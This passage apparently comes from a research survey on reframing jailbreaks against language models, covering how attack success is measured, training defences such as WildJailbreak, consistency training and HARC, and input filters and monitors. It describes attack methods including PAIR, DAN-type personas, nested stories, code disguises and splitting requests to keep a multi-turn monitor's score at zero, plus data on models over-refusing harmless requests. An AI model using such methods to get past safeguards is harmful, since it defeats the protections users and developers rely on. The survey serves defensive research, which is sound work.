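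Sakib and colleagues labelled answers using their similarity to unsafe examples. They argue that the labels are reliable because the answers labelled unsafe were, on average, more similar to those examples. But this pattern would be likely even if the labels had nothing to do with harm, because the same similarities were used to assign them.

### Evidence that the harmful goal can survive

A separate experiment provides stronger evidence for THREAT. Sakib and colleagues tested it on five open models with requests from HarmBench, and a judge model assessed each answer against the harmful behaviour under test. If a rewritten question had become harmless, the answer to it should therefore have failed the judge's assessment.

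The study used two rules to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. The first, from earlier work, counts an answer as a success only if it carries out the harmful request. The second, written for the study, counts as a success any answer that does not challenge the harmful intent. Models labelled "hardened" had extra training against jailbreaks.

| Model | ASR if the answer must carry out the request | ASR if the answer must only fail to challenge it |
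|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 68.4% | 63.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75.6% | 68.8% |

The first rule is closer to the usual meaning of a jailbreak, and under it THREAT succeeded 54–76% of the time. If the judge was even roughly right, many of the rewrites kept the original harmful goal.

The second rule raised the success rate by 16 percentage points on the Mistral model but lowered it on three of the other models. The decreases are surprising because the second rule sounds more lenient, since an answer can go along with a request without helping much. Some answers may have carried out the request while also objecting to it, for example by adding a warning, or the judge may have applied the rules inconsistently.

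The choice of rule also affects how THREAT compares with other attacks. Sakib and colleagues compare its score of 70.3% on the Mistral model with 70% for another attack, Adversarial Reasoning. But the first rule comes from the paper that introduced Adversarial Reasoning, and THREAT scored only 54.1% by that rule.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model fulfilled the request from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that judges often mix up. THREAT's first rule mostly addresses whether the model fulfilled the request. Its second rule is about the model's attitude, which doesn't answer either question.

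In one of Sakib and colleagues' examples, the original request was for a personalised email persuading a named woman to click on a malware link. The rewrite kept the woman, the message and the link, but no longer mentioned malware. The model wrote a persuasive email with a space for the link.

Sakib and colleagues count this as a failure under the first rule, because the answer gave no technical help with malware. But the original request asked only for a deceptive email, and the model wrote one that a criminal could use after adding a link. Their reading of the rule therefore seems too strict here.

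The rewritten request also looks like an ordinary marketing task. A test that compared only the prompts might miss that the harmful goal remains, especially if the judge is told not to infer missing intent from the original, as in *DARWIN*. The attacker in the hate speech example ends up with help for a different purpose, while the one in the email example hides his purpose and gets what he wanted. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to assess how useful the answer would be to someone with the original goal.

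### What happens when people check the answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, asked this question about five attacks, including PAIR, TAP and ReNeLLM. They ran 200 AdvBench requests on four older models, and five graduate students judged whether the answers gave detailed, accurate help with the original request. The students counted 2–22.5% as successes, depending on the attack and the model, compared with 33.5–94% for a keyword check for refusals and 11–65% for HarmBench's trained judge.

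On GPT-4o mini, HarmBench's judge gave ReNeLLM an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.5%, while the students gave it 22.5%. Meaning drift accounts for part of this gap. ReNeLLM sometimes turned a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft, and a judge that checks only for harmful content could still count the answer as a success.

Attacks often failed because the answers were vague. The disguises added so much irrelevant material that the model wrote little about the harmful goal. These requests may have kept their meaning, but the attacker still didn't get a useful answer.

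An answer can also be detailed but wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models wrote something false that looked harmful instead of refusing. Five judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps, still counted 42%. They hadn't independently confirmed that every answer was wrong, so some of these jailbreak verdicts may have been correct.

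Wu and colleagues then applied their method to answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successes. On three of the four, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers. Liu and colleagues found relatively few answers that failed because of factual errors, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues also rejected answers that were irrelevant or incomplete.

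### The jailbreak tax

Even if a rewritten prompt keeps its harmful goal, the disguise may make the model's answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss and introduced a way to measure it. Few people can tell whether weapon instructions would work, so the team used maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions on these subjects, jailbroke the models, and checked how many answers were right.

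jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. Jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't increase the tax.

On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% right. The PAIR attack reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave about 8% of the answers correct. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. An attack's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy.

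Some of the accuracy lost under PAIR may come from rewrites that change the question's meaning. If a rewrite changes a number in a maths problem, the model can solve the new problem correctly and still give the wrong answer to the original. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling PAIR's attacking model to change only the context around the question.

They took another precaution in an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model reworded maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, so that Claude would refuse them, then replaced those subjects with harmless but equally odd ones, such as unicorns. The team kept a problem only if Claude solved the unicorn version, which suggested that the first rewording had preserved the maths. PAIR and TAP got answers over 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% under the attacks the team tested. The unicorn check covers the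 rewording that created the test, but not any changes the attacks made afterwards.

Accuracy fell further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. Both attacks split the request into pieces and disguised the answer, so the model had more to do than it would after a simple change of wording. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, because the loss varies so much between attacks.

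*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions and found that the jailbreak tax was small for the more capable model. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average.

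Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from greater capability when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The difference may come partly from the attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which don't require a model to reword the question, so its meaning is less likely to drift. Their results are good evidence that a wrapper no longer reduces the strongest Claude models' performance much, but weaker evidence about rewriting systems such as THREAT, which the study didn't test. The study also used only Claude models and harmless questions. Even so, its advice that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable seems sound.

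### Checks for a sound study

A study of rewriting should compare each final prompt with the original request, not just with the previous version. Human reviewers could do this for a sample without knowing which prompts had worked. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewords answers, combines human review with an automatic test that accepts a rewording only if each text implies the other. Applied to prompts, the same test should reject the hate speech example, because wanting to prevent division doesn't imply wanting to promote hatred.

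The judge should then assess the answer against the original request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way, and *JailMeter* also requires the answer to be complete.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a still stricter standard. Its judge compares the attack's answer with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request, and the attack succeeds only if its answer is at least as harmful. If rewriting has made the request harmless, the answer should fail this test. The comparison would also help with the email example, because it would show whether leaving out the malware made the email less useful to a criminal.

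Outside researchers rarely have access to a leading model without safety training. They could instead put questions with known answers through the same rewriting system and measure how much accuracy falls.

Researchers should also publish the judge's instructions and the minimum score that counts as a success, and check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human labels, as Wan and colleagues recommend. In one of their comparisons, a judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

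The refusal count would be more informative alongside a control group of harmless questions on the same subjects. If GPT-4o also refused about 1% of those, its 15 refusals of THREAT's prompts would be what we would expect if the rewrites had become harmless.

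## Can training teach a model to judge the goal and not the wording?

If a jailbreak works because refusal training never covered a certain kind of wording, adding examples of that wording should stop it, but the model can learn the wrong lesson from them. Suppose the bakery trains its assistant to refuse whenever a customer asks it to play a retired baker and recite the secret recipe. The assistant might learn to protect the recipe in any setting, or it might learn only to refuse requests to play a retired baker. To find out which, researchers have to test it on disguises that weren't in its training and on harmless requests that use the retired-baker disguise.

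### Reframed examples and harmless look-alikes

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a large public training set for this purpose. The researchers began with about 16,850 prompts from real chatbot logs that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts, listed 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 look for more in the rest. After merging near-duplicates, they had about 5,700 tactics.

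To build the WildJailbreak dataset, the researchers used language models to reframe plain harmful requests, applying two to seven of these tactics at a time. They discarded results that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful, and paired each remaining request with the refusal written for its plain version. They also applied the tactics to harmless requests and paired these with helpful answers. The dataset has 262,000 examples, covering harmful and harmless requests in both plain and reframed versions.

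To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the set.

| Safety examples added | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, DAN-type prompts | Refused, reframed harmless requests | Refused, plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
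| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on plain examples did little to stop reframed attacks, but adding reframed examples stopped nearly all of them. This is good evidence that gaps in refusal training were a large part of the problem, at least in this model.

Training on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks was just as important. Without them, the model refused 136 of 250 such requests, compared with 4 when it was trained on all four parts of the data. Testing only on the plain harmless requests from XSTest would barely have shown this problem.

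The 1.7% comes from test prompts that the researchers made in the same way as the training data. The DAN-type prompts came from elsewhere, and 14.0% of them still worked. What the model learned therefore carried over to other wrappers, but less than its WildJailbreak score suggests.

### Copying the answer to the plain request

When a model refuses a plain request, that refusal is also a suitable answer to the reframed version. Consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer to both.

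Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. They collected harmful requests that each model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was wrapped in other text. They then trained the model to respond to the wrapped version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. The wrappers included role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. The training used only 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

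On one set of harmful requests, the ASR for Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues hadn't included any harmless examples in the training. They expected that adding some would reduce over-refusal but didn't test this, though the WildJailbreak results suggest they were right.

They also tried training the model so that its hidden states on the wrapped prompt matched those on the plain one. This version answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but its average attack success rate was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for the version that copied answers.

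Both versions assume that the wrapper should make no difference. This is reasonable for a DAN persona, which gives the model no good reason to answer, but less so for a penetration tester's written authorisation, which should change what a model is willing to do. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

#### Learning from the model's own attempts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that copying fixed answers leads a model to memorise the training examples. In their version, the model reads the wrapped request and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. The training signal for a token is:

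signal = log P(token | wrapped request, trained model) − log P(token | plain request, frozen copy)

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gave 0.005. The signal is log(0.5 / 0.005) ≈ 4.6, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model instead starts with "Sorry", which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the copy gave 0.8, the signal is log(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.4, and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

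Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests that PAIR had reworded, then tested them on 100 others. The original models answered 32–38% of the test prompts, and the trained ones answered 0–1%. Training the models to copy fixed answers worked almost as well, at 0–4%.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, rewarding prompts that drew harmful answers. The attackers succeeded on 97% of the test requests against the undefended models but on almost none against the models with the new training. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method. In the abstract, the older method defended successfully 87% of the time. In the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests, and in the results section it succeeded on about 5% on average and 12% at worst. If the results section is right, the older method was also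 fairly robust, and the new one improved on it only modestly.

An attacker that learns from rewards also needs some early successes. If the model refuses almost everything, the attacker receives few rewards and may learn little, so a more skilled attacker could still jailbreak the model.

The new method's clearer advantage was that it preserved more of the models' other abilities. After the older training, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, but it kept much more of its ability after the new training. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate for models trained against jailbreaks with the new method.

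### Training the internal states directly

Jailbreaks can weaken a model's harm signal, its refusal signal or both, so developers can try to strengthen these signals by training the hidden states directly.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model so that harmful content no longer produces the hidden states that used to lead to a harmful answer. In principle, this should work against any reframing, because it targets the harmful answer rather than the request. But THREAT's rewrites still succeeded 54–64% of the time on two models trained this way.

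HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, aims to make a model refuse whenever it detects harm. Chua and colleagues measure the harm signal, *h*, at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal, *r*, just before the answer. For a harmful request, training penalises the model if either falls below a target, *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *r*)

Suppose the target is 0.5 and a DAN-style prompt gives *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. The harm signal exceeds the target and adds no penalty, but the refusal signal adds 0.4, so training strengthens it. For a harmless request, the penalty applies when either signal is above zero. The formula raises both signals on the same examples but doesn't directly make one trigger the other, so any link between them has to develop during training.

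Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch requests whose harm the model detects only once it starts writing. They also penalise the model for changing its answers to harmless requests.

The table compares HARC with other methods on two open models. It gives the average ASR across PAIR, a persuasion attack, DeepInception's nested stories, and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code. It also gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused.

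| Training | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, Qwen2.5 7B | Over-refusal, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Copying refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend, which also alters hidden states, had the lowest attack success rate but refused nearly every harmless question. Circuit breakers worked well on Llama but poorly on Qwen, where the DeepInception attack still succeeded 64.7% of the time. These results come from Chua and colleagues' own runs of a rival method, which might have done better with different settings.

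The best comparison for HARC is with copying refusals, because both used the same training examples. HARC reduced the ASR and over-refusal, which suggests that the extra penalties helped. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, HARC made Qwen refuse less but Llama slightly more.

HARC reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks on Llama from 65.5% to 1.0%, but reduced CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The hidden states for CodeAttack prompts contained almost no harm or refusal signal, so the training had little to strengthen. On a larger Llama model, CodeAttack still succeeded 24.2% of the time, while the other three attacks each succeeded less than 1% of the time.

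Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew how HARC worked. They found that retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples could undo the defence. This matters for open models, which anyone can retrain, but a user typing into a chat window couldn't do it.

### Reasoning about a written policy

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, a developer trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. If the bakery's policy said to protect the house recipe but answer general baking questions, the assistant would first work out which part of the policy applied to the retired baker's scene. This could help against reframing because the model has to identify what the user wants before it decides whether to help.

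The effect of this training is hard to judge by comparing successive products such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which may differ in many other ways. Open models allow a cleaner test because researchers can add the training and keep everything else the same.

Mao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety. This reduced the PAIR attack's success rate from 68–82% to 23–38%, but the largest model's average score on mathematics, science and coding tests fell from 85.8% to 77.0%. Training on SafeChain, another set of safety reasoning examples, barely changed the average attack success rate.

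*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training a model on harmless reasoning problems can also teach it to reason its way out of refusing. It reports that adding a small number of STAR-1 examples to that training was enough to counter the effect.

#### Correcting the step that goes wrong

Reasoning about safety doesn't help if the model recognises a risk and then justifies answering anyway. Mao and colleagues designed Chain-of-Guardrail to correct this. They divide the model's reasoning into recognising the risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. A classifier identifies how the model justified answering.

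They use this diagnosis to create training examples in two ways. One keeps the part of the reasoning that identifies the risk and rewrites the rest to lead to a safe response. The other keeps all the original reasoning and adds a final check that catches the mistake. The second method trains the model only on the check and the final answer, so that it doesn't learn to imitate the bad reasoning. Without this precaution, PAIR's success rate on the smallest model was 59.8% instead of 26.8%.

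Rewriting the reasoning worked slightly better overall. On Qwen3 32B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 80.4% to 17.1% and that of WildJailbreak prompts from 35.2% to 3.2%. The model's average score on the reasoning tests fell only slightly, from 85.8% to 84.9%. Another method, SafeKey, reduced PAIR's success rate further, to 10.4%, but lowered the reasoning score to 75.0%.

The main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission because Mao and colleagues made their training examples from 15,000 harmful requests. The WildJailbreak experiment showed that a model trained for safety only on such requests can badly over-refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Stable mathematics scores don't rule this out, since a model could keep them and still refuse a novelist's harmless request.

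### Training in a safe role

Models tend to stay in character, so giving them a conscientious character can make them safer. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a character permanent, so that any persona a user assigned to the model would have to compete with it.

The language model Qwen3-Max wrote a profile of an honest, kind and capable fictional person, then answered 609 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person. The training data also included the questions rewritten as everyday situations, so that the trained model wouldn't simply learn how to fill in questionnaires. For example, a question about making friends easily became one about accepting a new neighbour's invitation. Only 240 refusals of harmful questions were added, also written in character. None of the examples mentioned the role, so the model had to infer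 it from the answers.

For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations and standard refusals of the same 240 questions, with an almost identical total amount of text. The table gives the ASR for DAN-type templates and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered in full.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, standard refusals | ASR, safe role | Harmless answered, standard refusals | Harmless answered, safe role |
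|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 4% | 1% | 24% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 30% | 14% | 30% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54% | 26% | 27% | 24% | 36% |
| LRC-4B | 70% | 60% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 61% | 51% | 55% | 26% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7% | 1% | 7% | 57% | 66% |

The safe role did better than standard refusals on three of the first four models, which had little or no safety training. It did worse than standard refusals against these templates on the two Instruct models, which already followed instructions and refused most plain harmful requests. Pang and colleagues suggest that such a model already has a settled character, which the new role has to displace. This is a considerable drawback because developers would want to protect finished models like these.

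Models with the safe role generally refused fewer harmless questions than those with standard refusals, but many still refused far too often. Llama, for example, failed to fully answer almost half of the XSTest questions. The everyday situations seem to have helped. After Pang and colleagues added them, the share of harmless questions that Gemma answered in full rose from 10% to 42%, although its average ASR also rose slightly, from 0.7% to 1.8%.

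The role also had some effect after an answer had begun. When the researchers forced Llama to start with an agreeable phrase, it gave harmful answers 17% of the time with the safe role and 43% with standard refusals. But on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, the safe role raised the rate from 23% before training to 29%.

Describing the safe role in the system prompt was less effective than training the model in it. On LRC-4B, the description reduced the average attack success rate across all the tests from 37% to 33%, while training reduced it to 19%. This suggests that training gives a model a character more reliably than instructions, which other instructions can contradict.

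Other methods also address role-play. Irpan and colleagues trained on role-play wrappers, and HARC nearly stopped nested-story attacks. Both have been more promising than Chowdhury and colleagues' direct edits to hidden states, which made two of their models refuse many harmless requests.

### Safe partial answers

All these methods mostly teach a model when to refuse, but neither refusing nor answering is clearly right when honest and dishonest users send the same message. If the bakery's assistant won't discuss how people baked its cake a century ago, it fails to help local historians, but a full answer could reveal the secret recipe. The assistant could instead describe the ovens, flours and baking methods of the period.

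OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages safe partial answers by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. If a refusal scored 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.2. A safe partial answer that scored 1 and 0.7 would get 0.7, while a complete but unsafe answer would get 0 because its safety score would be 0.

This training should make some reframing less useful, because the model no longer has to decide whether the user is honest. An attacker who passes for a historian gets only what a real historian would get. The training helps less when honest users need the dangerous detail, as a penetration tester might. An attacker could also try to combine several partial answers into a full one.

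#### Learning from restated requests

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give safe partial answers by learning from its own revisions. The model first restates a sensitive request to express a legitimate need that might lie behind it. It follows written guidelines based largely on the philosophers John Stuart Mill, who held that only harm to others justifies restricting people, and Joel Feinberg, who argued for the least restrictive measure that works. The model then uses the restated request to improve its original answer. A judge model keeps only the revised answers that are more helpful, and *SHARD* trains the model to give these in response to the original requests. After training, the model no longer needs to restate requests.

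The process resembles a reframing attack, but with the opposite aim. An attacker rewords a request to hide its harmful goal, and the attack fails if the new wording changes that goal. SHARD is meant to make that change, replacing the harmful goal with a harmless one.

The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's for five of the seven open models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rated the trained model's answer more helpful 89.7% of the time and less helpful 9.1%. Neither Mistral model improved. The judge nearly always rated the two models' answers as equally safe, but in a small check it agreed with the majority of human raters on only 82% of safety comparisons.

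Before training, the restating process helped most on the most harmful requests, where the original answers were usually refusals. On harmless requests, the judge preferred the original and new answers equally often.

Restating the request contributed less than the method's name suggests. When Manoranjan and colleagues left out this step, two Qwen models did about as well on one test set and somewhat worse on the other. When they left out the step that improves the answer, the advantage over the original answers mostly disappeared or reversed. The models seem to benefit mainly from revising a first draft.

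In one example, a user asked about the process for "terminating" people he disliked. The trained model refused and then explained how an employer can lawfully dismiss staff. The response was safe but may not have been useful to him.

SHARD hasn't been tested against reframing. Manoranjan and colleagues describe one of their evaluations as adversarial, but it used HarmBench's requests as written, with no jailbreak. The success rate ranged from 0.25% for Qwen3.5 27B to 38.8% for Mistral 7B. The missing test matters because SHARD teaches a model to look for innocent explanations, and inventing those is one way reasoning models end up giving harmful answers. SHARD is safe only if the model also keeps harmful details out of its answer, and a convincing reframing might make it less likely to do so.

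### Which defences met a new kind of attack?

The table compares what researchers used to train the models with what they used to test them. The last column shows whether they trained an attacker specifically against the defended model.

| Method | Reframing in training | Reframing in the tests | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Tactics from real chats | The same tactics, plus DAN-type prompts | No |
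| Consistency training, Irpan and colleagues | Role-play, added text, long lists | A mixture of seen and unseen jailbreaks | No |
| On-policy consistency training, Han and colleagues | PAIR | PAIR on new requests, plus the attacker's prompts | Yes |
| HARC, Chua and colleagues | Harmful requests from a public set | PAIR, persuasion, nested stories, code | No |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, Mao and colleagues | Harmful requests from public sets | WildJailbreak, PAIR, machine-optimised suffixes | No |
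| Safe role, Pang and colleagues | Plain harmful questions | DAN-type templates, forced openings | No |
| SHARD, Manoranjan and colleagues | Sensitive requests from two public sets | None | No |

HARC and the safe role provide the best evidence that training can carry over to other kinds of reframing, because neither depended on examples of the attacks used in the tests. But HARC did little against requests disguised as code, and the safe role barely helped models that already had safety training. Pang and colleagues also report good results on unseen "jailbreak domains", but these are new subjects rather than new ways of disguising a request.

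Irpan and colleagues' combined score doesn't show how well consistency training worked on unseen jailbreaks alone. A model could do very well on familiar wrappers and much worse on new ones, and the average would hide the difference.

Only Han and colleagues trained an attacker against their defence, and that attacker was a small model with a fixed amount of training. The other results come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A real attacker who found that stories no longer worked could switch to code, and HARC's results suggest that this might succeed.

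Most of the evidence also comes from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, although HARC still worked on models with about 70 billion. The only commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Developers could combine these methods, but the effects may not add up. When Chua and colleagues combined HARC with training on pairs of better and worse answers, the average ASR fell from 9.2% to 1.5% on Llama but rose from 13.3% to 26.0% on Qwen.

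## Can filters around the model catch what it misses?

Even the better training methods leave gaps, as HARC did with requests disguised as code, so developers also put checks around the model. Some checks alter the prompt before it reaches the model. Others inspect the prompt, the answer or both, and block what looks harmful. Many early checks target machine-optimised suffixes and do little against harmful requests in ordinary language.

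### Checks designed for nonsense suffixes

A machine-optimised suffix usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 1,000. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set a perplexity filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain AdvBench request. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes on each of five open models, but it also flagged 6–9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the version.

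Jain and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model. On Vicuna 7B, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without the attack suffix. On Alpaca 7B, the ASR fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model answered 95% of harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing removes the suffix but keeps the request, so it helps only if the model would refuse the request alone. It also made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% worse, and 15% worse on one model.

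*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority result. It relies on suffixes being fragile, since changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. However, a story used to reframe a request keeps its meaning when a few characters change.

Another defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attack suffix is short enough, one of these versions is the plain harmful request, which the filter has a good chance of recognising. Its designers used this to prove a guarantee, but it assumes that the attack comes at the end of the prompt. If a persona comes before the request, deleting from the end removes the request first and leaves the persona.

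Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such defences with 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials. Erasing more tokens did not change the ASR, and SmoothLLM's character changes increased it. Nobody had adapted the prompts to these defences, so an attacker who knew about them could probably do at least as well.

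They also tested a monitor for attacks spread over several messages. It gives each message a score, positive if the message looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

Suppose the monitor stops a conversation when the total reaches 2. Three messages that each score 0.8 bring the total to 2.4, so it stops the conversation at the third. But if the attacker splits the request into messages that each score −0.2, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. In the tests, the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The published design didn't specify a scoring rule, so Pratap and colleagues chose this one, and a different rule might work better.

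### Asking what the user wants

Some prompt-level defences are better suited to countering reframing because they work with meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced random character changes with rewrites meant to preserve meaning, such as summaries and translations. A summary of a long persona prompt might drop the persona and keep the question, but a faithful summary would also keep a false claim about why the user was asking.

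A more direct approach is to ask the model what the user wants. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) first asked the model to state the essential intention of a prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. They then told it to answer with that intention in mind and to follow its safety policy. The table compares the resulting ASR with SmoothLLM's.

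| Model | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | DAN-type prompts | 48.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | Nested stories | 90.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Nonsense suffixes | 83.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAN-type prompts | 14.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nested stories | 35.1% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek 67B | DAN-type prompts | 53.1% | 26.9% | 3.8% |
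| DeepSeek 67B | Nested stories | 94.4% | 51.0% | 7.6% |

SmoothLLM worked well against suffixes but barely affected nested stories on two of the three models, whereas intention analysis worked against both attacks. Some of the benefit of intention analysis may come from mentioning safety, since a short safety reminder also reduced the success of nested stories to zero on Llama 3 8B. On Vicuna 7B, however, 55.4% of nested stories still succeeded with the reminder, so stating the intention may have helped the weaker model more.

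Intention analysis made some models less helpful. In a test that compares answers to ordinary questions, Llama 3 8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, although Vicuna 13B's rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues' main tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so these figures could understate over-refusal. The method also can't help when a prompt gives no sign of harmful intent.

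### Moderation models

A developer can also use a separate safety classifier. General moderation tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, look for types of harmful content. Classifiers have a mixed record on reframed prompts. Prompt-Guard stopped the popular wrappers that Chu and colleagues tested, but Llama Guard 3 missed most of Zhao and colleagues' persuasion prompts.

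A more capable model may do better. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues had 48 students try to jailbreak a small Italian model over several messages. They then gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded, and asked whether each user was attempting one. GPT-5 identified the attempt in 60 conversations (65.9%), or 71 (78.0%) when given a list of known techniques.

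The test included no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether giving GPT-5 a list of techniques made it better at recognising attacks or just more likely to flag any conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missing an attack is worse than blocking a harmless prompt. That may be true of a single prompt, but a service with millions of users receives far more harmless prompts than attacks.

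### At which stage do the defences fail?

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, investigated which defences reframing gets past. They divided safety into four checkpoints: the wording of the request, its purpose, the wording of the answer, and what the answer could be used for. They designed 13 ways of changing a request, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. Including the unmodified requests, they ran 3,312 tests across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

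A judge model graded each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The usual ASR counted only the 3s. A weighted rate also gave a third of a point for a 1 and two-thirds for a 2. If every answer earned a 2 by supplying most of what the attacker wanted, the ASR would be 0% but the weighted rate 67%.

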